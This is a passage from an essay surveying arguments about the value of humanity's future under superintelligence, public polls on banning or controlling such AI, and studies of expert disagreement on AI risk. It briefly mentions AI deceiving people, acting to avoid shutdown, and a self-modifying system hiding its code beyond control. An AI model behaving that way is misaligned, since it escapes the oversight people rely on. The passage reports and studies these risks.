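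### Whether later generations would find the best future

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether people with plenty of time, wealth and advice from superintelligent machines would work out what is best and then pursue it. Like Carlsmith, they doubt that reflection would lead people to agree.

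They argue that people agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same point and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either. Oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting and going on strike, and chickens can't protest or strike. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return.

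Their main argument is a dilemma about moral realism. If realism is true, the correct morality may be so strange that people refuse to act on it once they learn it, or avoid learning it at all. If realism is false, people have no moral truth to converge on and will probably end up with different values. But then there is also no single best future to miss, so each person can say only that the future falls short of what they would have chosen.

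MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is most likely to come from compromise, if some people discover what is best and bargain with the rest. Someone who wants only a long life in a pleasant village might happily give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for help with the village.

### Caring only about existential catastrophe

If much depends on what happens after humanity survives, thinking only about catastrophe may be a mistake. Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this rule.

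Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K₀ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. An action changes these to P₁ and K₁. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action changes the expected value of the future by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving the futures without one. Maxipok is based only on P.

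In the paper's example, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. If K₀ is 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government makes the future four points worse on average, but anyone following Maxipok should support it.

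If every future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, no action could change K much, so Maxipok would do no harm. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy. The blog post *why i do not have bimodal prediction on future value* describes a familiar version, in which all humans die immediately unless someone has solved the alignment problem, in which case the result is roughly utopia.

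*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually approach the best form of society. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart.

Another view is that value has an upper limit, which any pleasant future almost reaches. The paper replies that badness seems to have no such limit, since making a hell ten times bigger makes it many times worse. If one happy solar system nearly reaches the upper limit, the torment possible around 10²² stars would far outweigh any possible good. Even a minuscule chance of such torment could then make extinction preferable to survival, and that conclusion does not support Maxipok.

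The third argument is that the best use of matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every future not devoted to it nearly worthless. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. But most of us would hesitate to trade ten years as good as our best moments for three days of the best possible experience and nearly ten years of feeling nothing much. The paper leaves the question open because human reactions may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

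Its more important reply is that different groups may divide the universe. If the groups that pursue the best use control 30% of all resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is neither nearly perfect nor nearly worthless. Helping those groups get a slightly larger share would then improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

This step depends on a forecast that the division will last. The paper suggests it could, because a star system would be hard to capture from light years away. If conquest is easier, or if the fastest-growing group eventually takes everything, the 30% might become 100% or zero, and Dichotomy could be right. The step also fails if value has a low upper limit and nobody creates anything bad, because a small share of the universe would then be enough for a nearly perfect future.

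The paper also argues that we should be uncertain about Dichotomy, and that this uncertainty tends to undermine it. If we put half our confidence in a spread of values and half in two extremes, our overall forecast includes many futures in between. This is a good argument against considering only catastrophe, but it doesn't show that Flourishing deserves as much attention as Surviving.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80%. If we survive, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 whatever we do, or to be worth 10 with room for us to improve it. A percentage point of Surviving is then worth 0.55 points. A point of Flourishing helps only if we survive and the second case holds, so it is worth 0.4. Taking Dichotomy seriously is enough to reverse the order in MacAskill's illustration, where a point of Flourishing was worth eight times as much as a point of Surviving.

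### Animals and digital minds

The description of common-sense utopia assumes that animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. An AI that faithfully carried out present human values might not reduce their suffering that far.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. They think this suffering may be enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. That depends on how bad the animals' lives are and how much they count. If a year of an average human life is worth 10, the total for 8 billion people is 80 billion. If the life of an average farmed animal is worth −1, farming cancels most of that total, and at −2 the world as a whole is well below zero. (The scores are illustrative.)

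Most people buy meat, and most also dislike cruelty to animals. An AI that went by what people buy would keep livestock farms and might build many more. If it instead looked at why people buy meat, it might find that they mainly want the taste at a low price, and it could produce the same meat without animals. The farms might then close even if people cared no more about chickens than before. Wild animal suffering is a harder case, because people who want to preserve nature usually want to preserve its predators and parasites too.

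Digital minds may be in more danger than farm animals, because their owners could have more to lose by freeing them. If conscious software did most of the world's work, there might be no cheap substitute for it. Designers could also create minds that enjoy serving people and never complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that owning such minds might still be wrong, and that if death is bad in itself, switching them off could be an enormous moral disaster.

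Giving digital minds full political rights might also be a mistake. If there were a million of them and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber today's 8 billion humans after 13 years and could win every election. For people who think human values are especially important, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost.

This is a serious problem with using common human values as a standard. A vote among humans counts the interests of animals and digital minds only to the extent that the voters care about them. Reflection may make people's preferences kinder, but the standard would still depend on human preferences.

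### Reasons to doubt that human survival is good

If humans treat other minds badly enough, it may not be good for humanity to survive. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) asks how good the future will be if humanity survives, counting every being whose interests matter morally.

Several philosophers have doubted that humanity's future will be very good. Parfit, in the last book he published in his lifetime, thought only that our descendants *might* make it so. Paul Taylor, who held that all living things have moral status, wrote in 1981 that from the viewpoint of the rest of life our extinction would probably deserve a hearty "Good riddance!" In 2018 Todd May argued that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because we torment so many animals and are so likely to continue. Mogensen adds that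 our treatment of animals may be a sign that we would також treat digital minds badly, since we might also regard them mainly as tools.

These arguments are about human extinction, not the end of all life. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to humans. A paperclip maximiser would kill those animals as well as humans, so Taylor's and May's concerns give no reason to welcome one.

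There are also reasons to want humanity to survive that don't depend on how happy future beings will be. Some philosophers think we should conserve humanity because it is something valuable that already exists. Mogensen describes another view, on which what matters is the quality of the values that govern the future. Our present values are surely mistaken in some ways, but they may be a better starting point than the indifference of nature or the values of a species that replaces us. On this view, our descendants could become very unlike us without humanity being lost, as long as their values changed for good reasons.

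### Whether ordinary alignment would be a catastrophe

Some utilitarians argue that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values would cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose it settles ten billion happy people around every star it can reach. Most people would call this an astonishing success. But if using all of each star's energy to produce pleasure would create a quadrillion times as much happiness, a total utilitarian should conclude that nearly all the possible value has been lost.

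Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. It does if humanity's potential means the best future open to us, which is one reading Ord considers. Greaves instead compares an outcome with what we could expect beforehand. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, the future has an expected value of 8, so a future worth 10 would be an improvement if ordinary alignment guaranteed it. Under Greaves's definition, only someone who had reason to expect much more would count that future as a catastrophe.

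A utilitarian who thinks that a future most people would like falls far short of the best might refuse to launch even a perfectly obedient AI. Suppose launching it would lead to a future worth 10, while waiting for a wiser generation has a 20% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and an 80% chance of extinction, worth 0. Waiting then has an expected value of 20, twice that of launching. The choice to wait would horrify almost everyone else, because it gives up a certain paradise for an 80% risk of extinction.

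One reply is that few people accept the utilitarian standard. Many would find a universe full of pleasure but without love, friendship or challenge quite undesirable, and would not consider it a loss if it were never created. Insisting on a utilitarian AI could also be self-defeating. If every religion and political movement likewise refused to cooperate on anything but an AI with its own values, the result might be extinction, which most of them consider far worse than a compromise.

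A more careful version of the claim is only that normal human values probably differ from what we would want if we were wiser and better informed. This version doesn't depend on utilitarianism being true, and many people might accept its standard. But we don't yet know what we would want then, so we can't be sure that ordinary values would lead to a great loss.

The other reply is that people can improve their values later. Common human values include wanting to learn and to correct one's mistakes, so an AI that served people well could help them do so. MacAskill would like the world to reach what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably include very low existential risk, many different moral outlooks, and careful thought before major decisions. An AI aligned with ordinary values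 might be a good way to get there.

Waiting for people to develop wiser values would not work if the AI locked in their present ones, or if the first settlers claimed the galaxies before anyone had thought about how to use them. Delaying settlement would keep those choices open, but it would not help the animals people farmed in the meantime.

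## Surveys and experiments on what people value

Philosophers who write about the end of humanity often guess what most people would say about it. Parfit thought that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and one that kills everyone. Häggström predicted that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. Psychologists have tested Parfit's guess, pollsters have asked the public about superintelligence, and other researchers have looked for moral values that every culture shares.

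### Morals that cultures share

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of living together. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages showing whether people considered such behaviour good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered it good. The exception was in the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

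There does seem to be something close to a universal morality, although the researchers looked only for behaviour that their theory predicted and relied on visiting anthropologists' written accounts. These shared rules clearly condemn an AI that kills our relatives and takes everything we own. They are much less helpful for judging a peaceful world under AI guardians. Deference to superiors might count in favour of obeying wise machines, while loyalty to one's own group might count against it. People who value both deference and loyalty can still disagree about which should come first.

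The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, made people choose between values. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, for example an elderly passenger or a child crossing the road. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old.

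The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. The difference over age might affect opinions about when to launch a superintelligence, since on Bostrom's figures the best launch date is earlier for old people than for young people. But participants chose to take part, and many were young men, so they don't represent their countries. Also, someone who would save a human over a pet may still be willing to give way to a wiser machine.

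### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to make a version of Parfit's comparison. In a simpler first study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad and 22% did not. That minority is surprisingly large if nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least for the deaths it caused. Perhaps some of them imagined a gentle extinction or thought that humanity deserved it.

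The same people felt strongly that humanity should prevent its extinction (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also thought funding this was somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 means equally important). When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5, close to the neutral midpoint. The average American in this sample therefore didn't clearly side with either the impersonal view, on which the world does get better, or the person-affecting view, on which it doesn't.

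In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The researchers described people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Parfit's own example had 99% of people dying, but the researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. This also makes it easier to agree with Parfit that the second difference is greater, because if only deaths count, the first difference is four times as large as the second, rather than 99 times as in his example.

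Each participant saw one of five versions:

- *Control.* The three outcomes, with nothing added.
- *Zebras.* The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras and no humans.
- *Sterilisation.* Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- *Reminder.* The text asks participants to consider long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future.
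- *Utopia.* Unless humanity goes extinct, it lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked it worst.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
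| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The four groups had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 members. Among the British and American adults, all the differences from the control version are statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation. The difference in the last column isn't significant either.

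Parfit was therefore right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them to think about the future. Schubert and colleagues explain that people feel for the victims and so focus on the deaths, and in that respect a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. The zebra result supports this explanation, because participants probably cared less about each zebra than about each human, which made the loss of the species stand out.

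Answers to the control version reflect forecasts as well as values, because participants have to guess what happens after the smaller catastrophe. Someone who expects civilisation never to recover from losing 80% of its people will think that most of the future is lost either way. The reminder partly corrects for this by mentioning recovery. About half the British participants and most of the American ones still thought the first difference was greater. Some of them may not have counted the lives of people who don't yet exist.

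The utopia version makes recovery certain and the future wonderful, and it adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the control version doesn't mention. We can't tell how much each change contributed, but the good future clearly matters, because many more people found extinction uniquely bad in this version than after the reminder alone. In the preliminary study, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was. Someone could consistently agree with Parfit about a utopia but disagree with him about the future they actually expect.

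People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought might lead more people to this opinion, but the evidence is thin. Torres has thought about extinction for years and still holds the equivalence view. The researchers recruited the people devoted to reducing existential risk largely through effective altruism channels, so these participants had probably already read or heard Parfit's argument.

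None of the versions involved AI or anyone taking humanity's place. The experiments suggest that people would regret the loss of a splendid human future more if they thought about it, but they don't show whether a splendid machine future would make up for that loss.

### What Americans say about building superintelligence

In 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, 63% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's US survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Newer polls describe the technology in more detail and offer people more choices.

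*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, in September and October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It told them that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. 30% then said that nobody should ever develop such AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was safe and controllable, while 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results.

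The firm asked again in late September 2026, this time polling 1,000 registered voters and defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

Support for stopping development depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, reports how 1,007 likely voters answered a series of forced choices. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how adults chose among four options.

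| Choice | Ban, stop or pause | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue (The Blaze) | 48% | 31% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until experts can evaluate its safety, or one of three other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 47% (slow down) |

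The first two rows both fit a ranking in which people prefer safety standards to a ban and a ban to no rules. At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban in one question but not in the other. Campaigners on either side could therefore quote a single row to claim that most Americans want a ban or that hardly any do.

These answers also mix values with forecasts. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw such a risk but did not ask for a pause, perhaps because they thought the benefits were worth it or that a pause wouldn't work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 survey in which most people worried that AI would harm humans, yet very few wanted to stop it altogether. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped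 for medical discoveries. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) adds that support for bans and slowdowns depends partly on how much people trust the government and AI companies, so two people who fear the same outcome equally can still give different answers.

### The reasons people give

The 2025 poll comes closer to measuring values, because participants also rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent called abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to develop it, and the same share called possible human extinction a good reason not to. But 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them probably thought extinction was too unlikely to worry about, and others may have been confused by the double negative, so the result probably doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of Americans are indifferent to extinction. To decide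 whether a danger is a good reason to stop, people have to judge how likely it is as well as how terrible it would be.

The answers about longer life are relevant to Bostrom's calculation, which gives enormous weight to curing ageing. 83% of participants thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans. Only 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. Part of the drop may reflect fear of the more powerful AI. Still, if many people don't want to abolish death, a calculation that counts every extra year as a benefit will overstate how much risk they would accept for longer lives.

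Participants also took a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Better-informed people may worry more, which would matter if the right standard is what people would want if they knew more. But the quiz partly measured concern, because it marked as correct the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, and people who believe those things have more reason to be afraid. People who described themselves as experts, or who worked in AI, were much more open to unrestricted development.

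### Human control, digital minds and replacement

People agree most strongly that AI should stay under human control. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported a similar result from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. People tend to agree with a statement when they can only agree or disagree, so the percentages may be too high, but majorities this large would probably remain if the questions were asked differently.

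Permanent guardians would therefore be unpopular, but people might accept guardians they could switch off. The polls don't show whether people value control for its own sake or only as protection, because the pollsters didn't ask about machines that were certain to stay kind. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The majority's greater fear is therefore closer to an obedient AI in the wrong hands than to the runaway systems in Carlsmith's argument.

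The most detailed evidence on digital minds comes from an older AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). Participants responded to statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 70% support for that ban. Similar majorities wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%), and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. So most respondents rejected both replacement by machines and the gentler alternative of humans gradually becoming machines.

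In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents also agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Someone can consistently think it wrong to create a being and wrong to mistreat it once it exists, as many people would say about a cloned child. But Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to care less about how humans treat it. The survey can't show whether one causes the other, but if seeing AI as dangerous does make people care less, warnings about AI risk could make them less willing to protect machines that could suffer.

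Opinions about digital minds also depend on the details of the scenario. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has experiences of its own. When the scenario included safeguards, 48% of the public gave supportive answers and 30% were opposed. When it said there were no safeguards, 21% were supportive and 60% were opposed. Many people who oppose sentient AI may therefore object to the conditions they expect it to live and work under rather than to the idea itself.

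None of these surveys directly asked the successionist's question of whether it would be good for conscious machines that are happier and kinder than humans to replace us. The closest result is from the 2025 poll, in which 65% said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These figures are consistent with Vox's guess that the average person would find replacement repugnant, but someone who dislikes handing decisions to machines today might not object to machines succeeding humanity in a thousand years.

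### Changes over time and between countries

Americans seem to have become more worried about the pace of AI development since 2023, though less than some headlines suggest. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were unsure. In the Associated Press poll three years later, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, leaving almost nobody unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the 2023 "too fast" share to 60%, so most of the apparent 15-point rise could come from how the two surveys handled people without an opinion.

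A recent article can also report old data. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) described a study in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article appeared in March 2026, but the 402 participants had answered in June 2023, some of them just after chatting with a bot for ten minutes. By September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording explains some of this difference too, because it is easier to be concerned that AI *could* be a threat than to worry that it *will* take over.

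YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares answers to the same question over time, shows that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The two groups probably differ less in how bad they think the end of humanity would be than in how likely they think it is or how much they trust the people developing AI.

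In a Russian poll from November 2026, pollsters asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could develop beyond human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 18% called them definitely justified and 41% probably justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The combined 59% is close to the 61% of American voters who expected humans to have little or no control over superintelligence, although the questions were different.

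Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern among American voters, but the Associated Press poll found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60. Since two polls in one country gave opposite results on age, small differences between countries may not reflect deep cultural values.

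### Whether the public should decide

Polls are fairly good evidence of what people want now, especially when several pollsters get similar answers to different questions, but much weaker evidence of what people would want after reflection. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, and most respondents have only a minute or two to imagine one. Like De Brigard's students, they may also prefer the life they already know. Among British adults, a few sentences about a happy future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 77%, so it isn't obvious which figure reflects their values.

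Even a stable majority can be wrong, as past majorities were about slavery. A careful poll of free adults at the time would have accurately recorded their approval of slavery, but it would have left out the enslaved people. Today's polls also leave out the animals and digital minds whose lives depend on the result.

The democratic reply is that people are entitled to decide about risks to their own lives even when they might be mistaken. A surgeon may know far more than her patient about an operation, but she still needs his consent, and he can refuse without giving a rigorous justification. By the same principle, if most people don't want companies to build superintelligence, the companies would have to persuade them before going ahead, not just claim that the public hasn't understood how good the outcome would be.

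This reply is strong, but it establishes only who may decide, not which outcomes are good. It also leaves open how large a majority should be needed and which people should vote. A superintelligence built in California could kill people in Nigeria and Indonesia, so a vote of Americans would give it no more legitimacy there than a decision by the company's board. Children and future generations, who can't vote, would also bear the risk.

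The principle doesn't always favour caution either, because people who hope a superintelligence will cure them may never have agreed to a ban. A fair vote would have to count both the patients who want to take the risk and the neighbours who don't, and a majority on either side would still risk the lives of the people it outvoted.

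## Whether experts on AI risk disagree about values or about forecasts

Pollsters seldom learn whether people who oppose superintelligence expect a disaster or simply dislike the future it is meant to bring. Experts explain their reasoning at greater length, so we can look for where their arguments diverge. Two research teams have done this, one by analysing podcast interviews and the other by having opponents argue with each other for eight weeks. Both found large differences in what people expect AI to do, but little sign that the two sides want different things. Their methods could easily have missed such a difference, though.

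### What divides the guests of one podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests include researchers and technology executives, and the interviews last two or three hours. The paper treats an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, which can be of five types. Each example comes from a guest.

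- *Factual*: what is or was the case. Countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.
- *Forecast*: what will happen. Superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- *Causal*: what leads to what. A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs.
- *Definitional*: what counts as what. True connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- *Evaluative*: what is good or bad. It is undesirable to replace human company with AI on dating apps.

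An evaluative premise is what we have been calling a value premise. Carlsmith's forecasts would fall partly under *forecast* and partly under *causal*.

Language models extracted the arguments by summarising what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, breaking the summaries into conclusions and premises, and adding unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude carried out each step separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their work and decided on the final version.

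Two doctoral students extracted chains by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the chains the models had extracted. Both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any invented content. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the students worked from summaries that language models had written. The human check that Koçak and colleagues report also doesn't cover the later steps, in which the models decided where two guests disagreed and what kind of disagreement it was.

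Of the 209 conclusions the models identified about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and used the models to judge whether one person could hold both conclusions. By this test, 82% of the pairs were incompatible. The figure was 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for AI companionship and its effects on human relationships, where guests on opposite sides were often talking about different things.

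Within each conflicting pair, the models searched for premises that contradicted one another. They classified a disagreement as a *root* if it did not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table gives each type's average share of the roots.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
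| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots of disagreement on existential risk and over 85% of those on jobs. Values and definitions make up 15% on existential risk and 40% on companionship, where causal claims are still the largest single type. Guests also talk about values more when they discuss companionship. Koçak and colleagues had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on that topic, and they could not show statistically that values and definitions divide guests more often than their share of the premises would predict.

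Two pairs of guests do disagree about values, at least in part. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human interaction but does not dispute her measurements. On jobs, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many of them. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. They also disagree about what society owes people who lose from a change that benefits the average person.

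Values made up 16.6% of the premises in the existential-risk arguments and 16.0% of all disagreements, so guests disputed values about as often as we would expect from how often they came up. Values made up only 11.1% of the root disagreements, but that figure depends on the models' judgement that many value disputes would disappear if the speakers settled something else.

On the other hand, some premises labelled evaluative have little to do with how good an outcome would be, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. So the share of roots that concern the value of outcomes may be even lower than 11%.

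### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects machines as smart as a cat before machines as smart as a person, which leaves time to add guardrails at every stage. He compares AI to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement rather than through a general theory of safety worked out in advance. He also thinks that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that people have little reason to build that drive into machines.

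Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. Mathematical verification can approach but never reach certainty, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code elsewhere.

The models found seven disagreements between these two arguments, of which three are roots:

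1. *Forecast.* LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
2. *Causal.* LeCun thinks well-behaved AIs could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster would leave no second chance to use them.
3. *Factual.* LeCun relies on the historical record of countermeasures. Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to a mistake from which nobody recovers.

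According to the models' analysis, the two men would no longer have reason to disagree on the other four points if they agreed on the first, which is how gradually AI would improve. Those four include the dispute over the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies.

Koçak and colleagues comment that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement isn't about values. That is surely true, but neither extracted chain contains an evaluative premise, stated or unstated. The conclusions, as the models worded them, are about whether people can manage the risks and whether permanent control is possible, and an argument about what is possible doesn't need the premise that extinction would be bad. A conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence would need an evaluative premise.

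The two conclusions may also not conflict. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can *guarantee* permanent safety, and LeCun could agree, since nobody can guarantee that a turbojet won't fail either. Suppose the risk of losing control were one in ten thousand each year, or about 1% over a century. One person might call this risk well managed and another might call it intolerable, because they disagree about how much risk the benefits are worth. Neither argument includes a number, so it is hard to tell how much of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy is of this kind.

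### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 participants for numerical forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven, who were worried about AI, were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

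The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Both groups wrote out their reasoning, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
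| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI causes at least one of them within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

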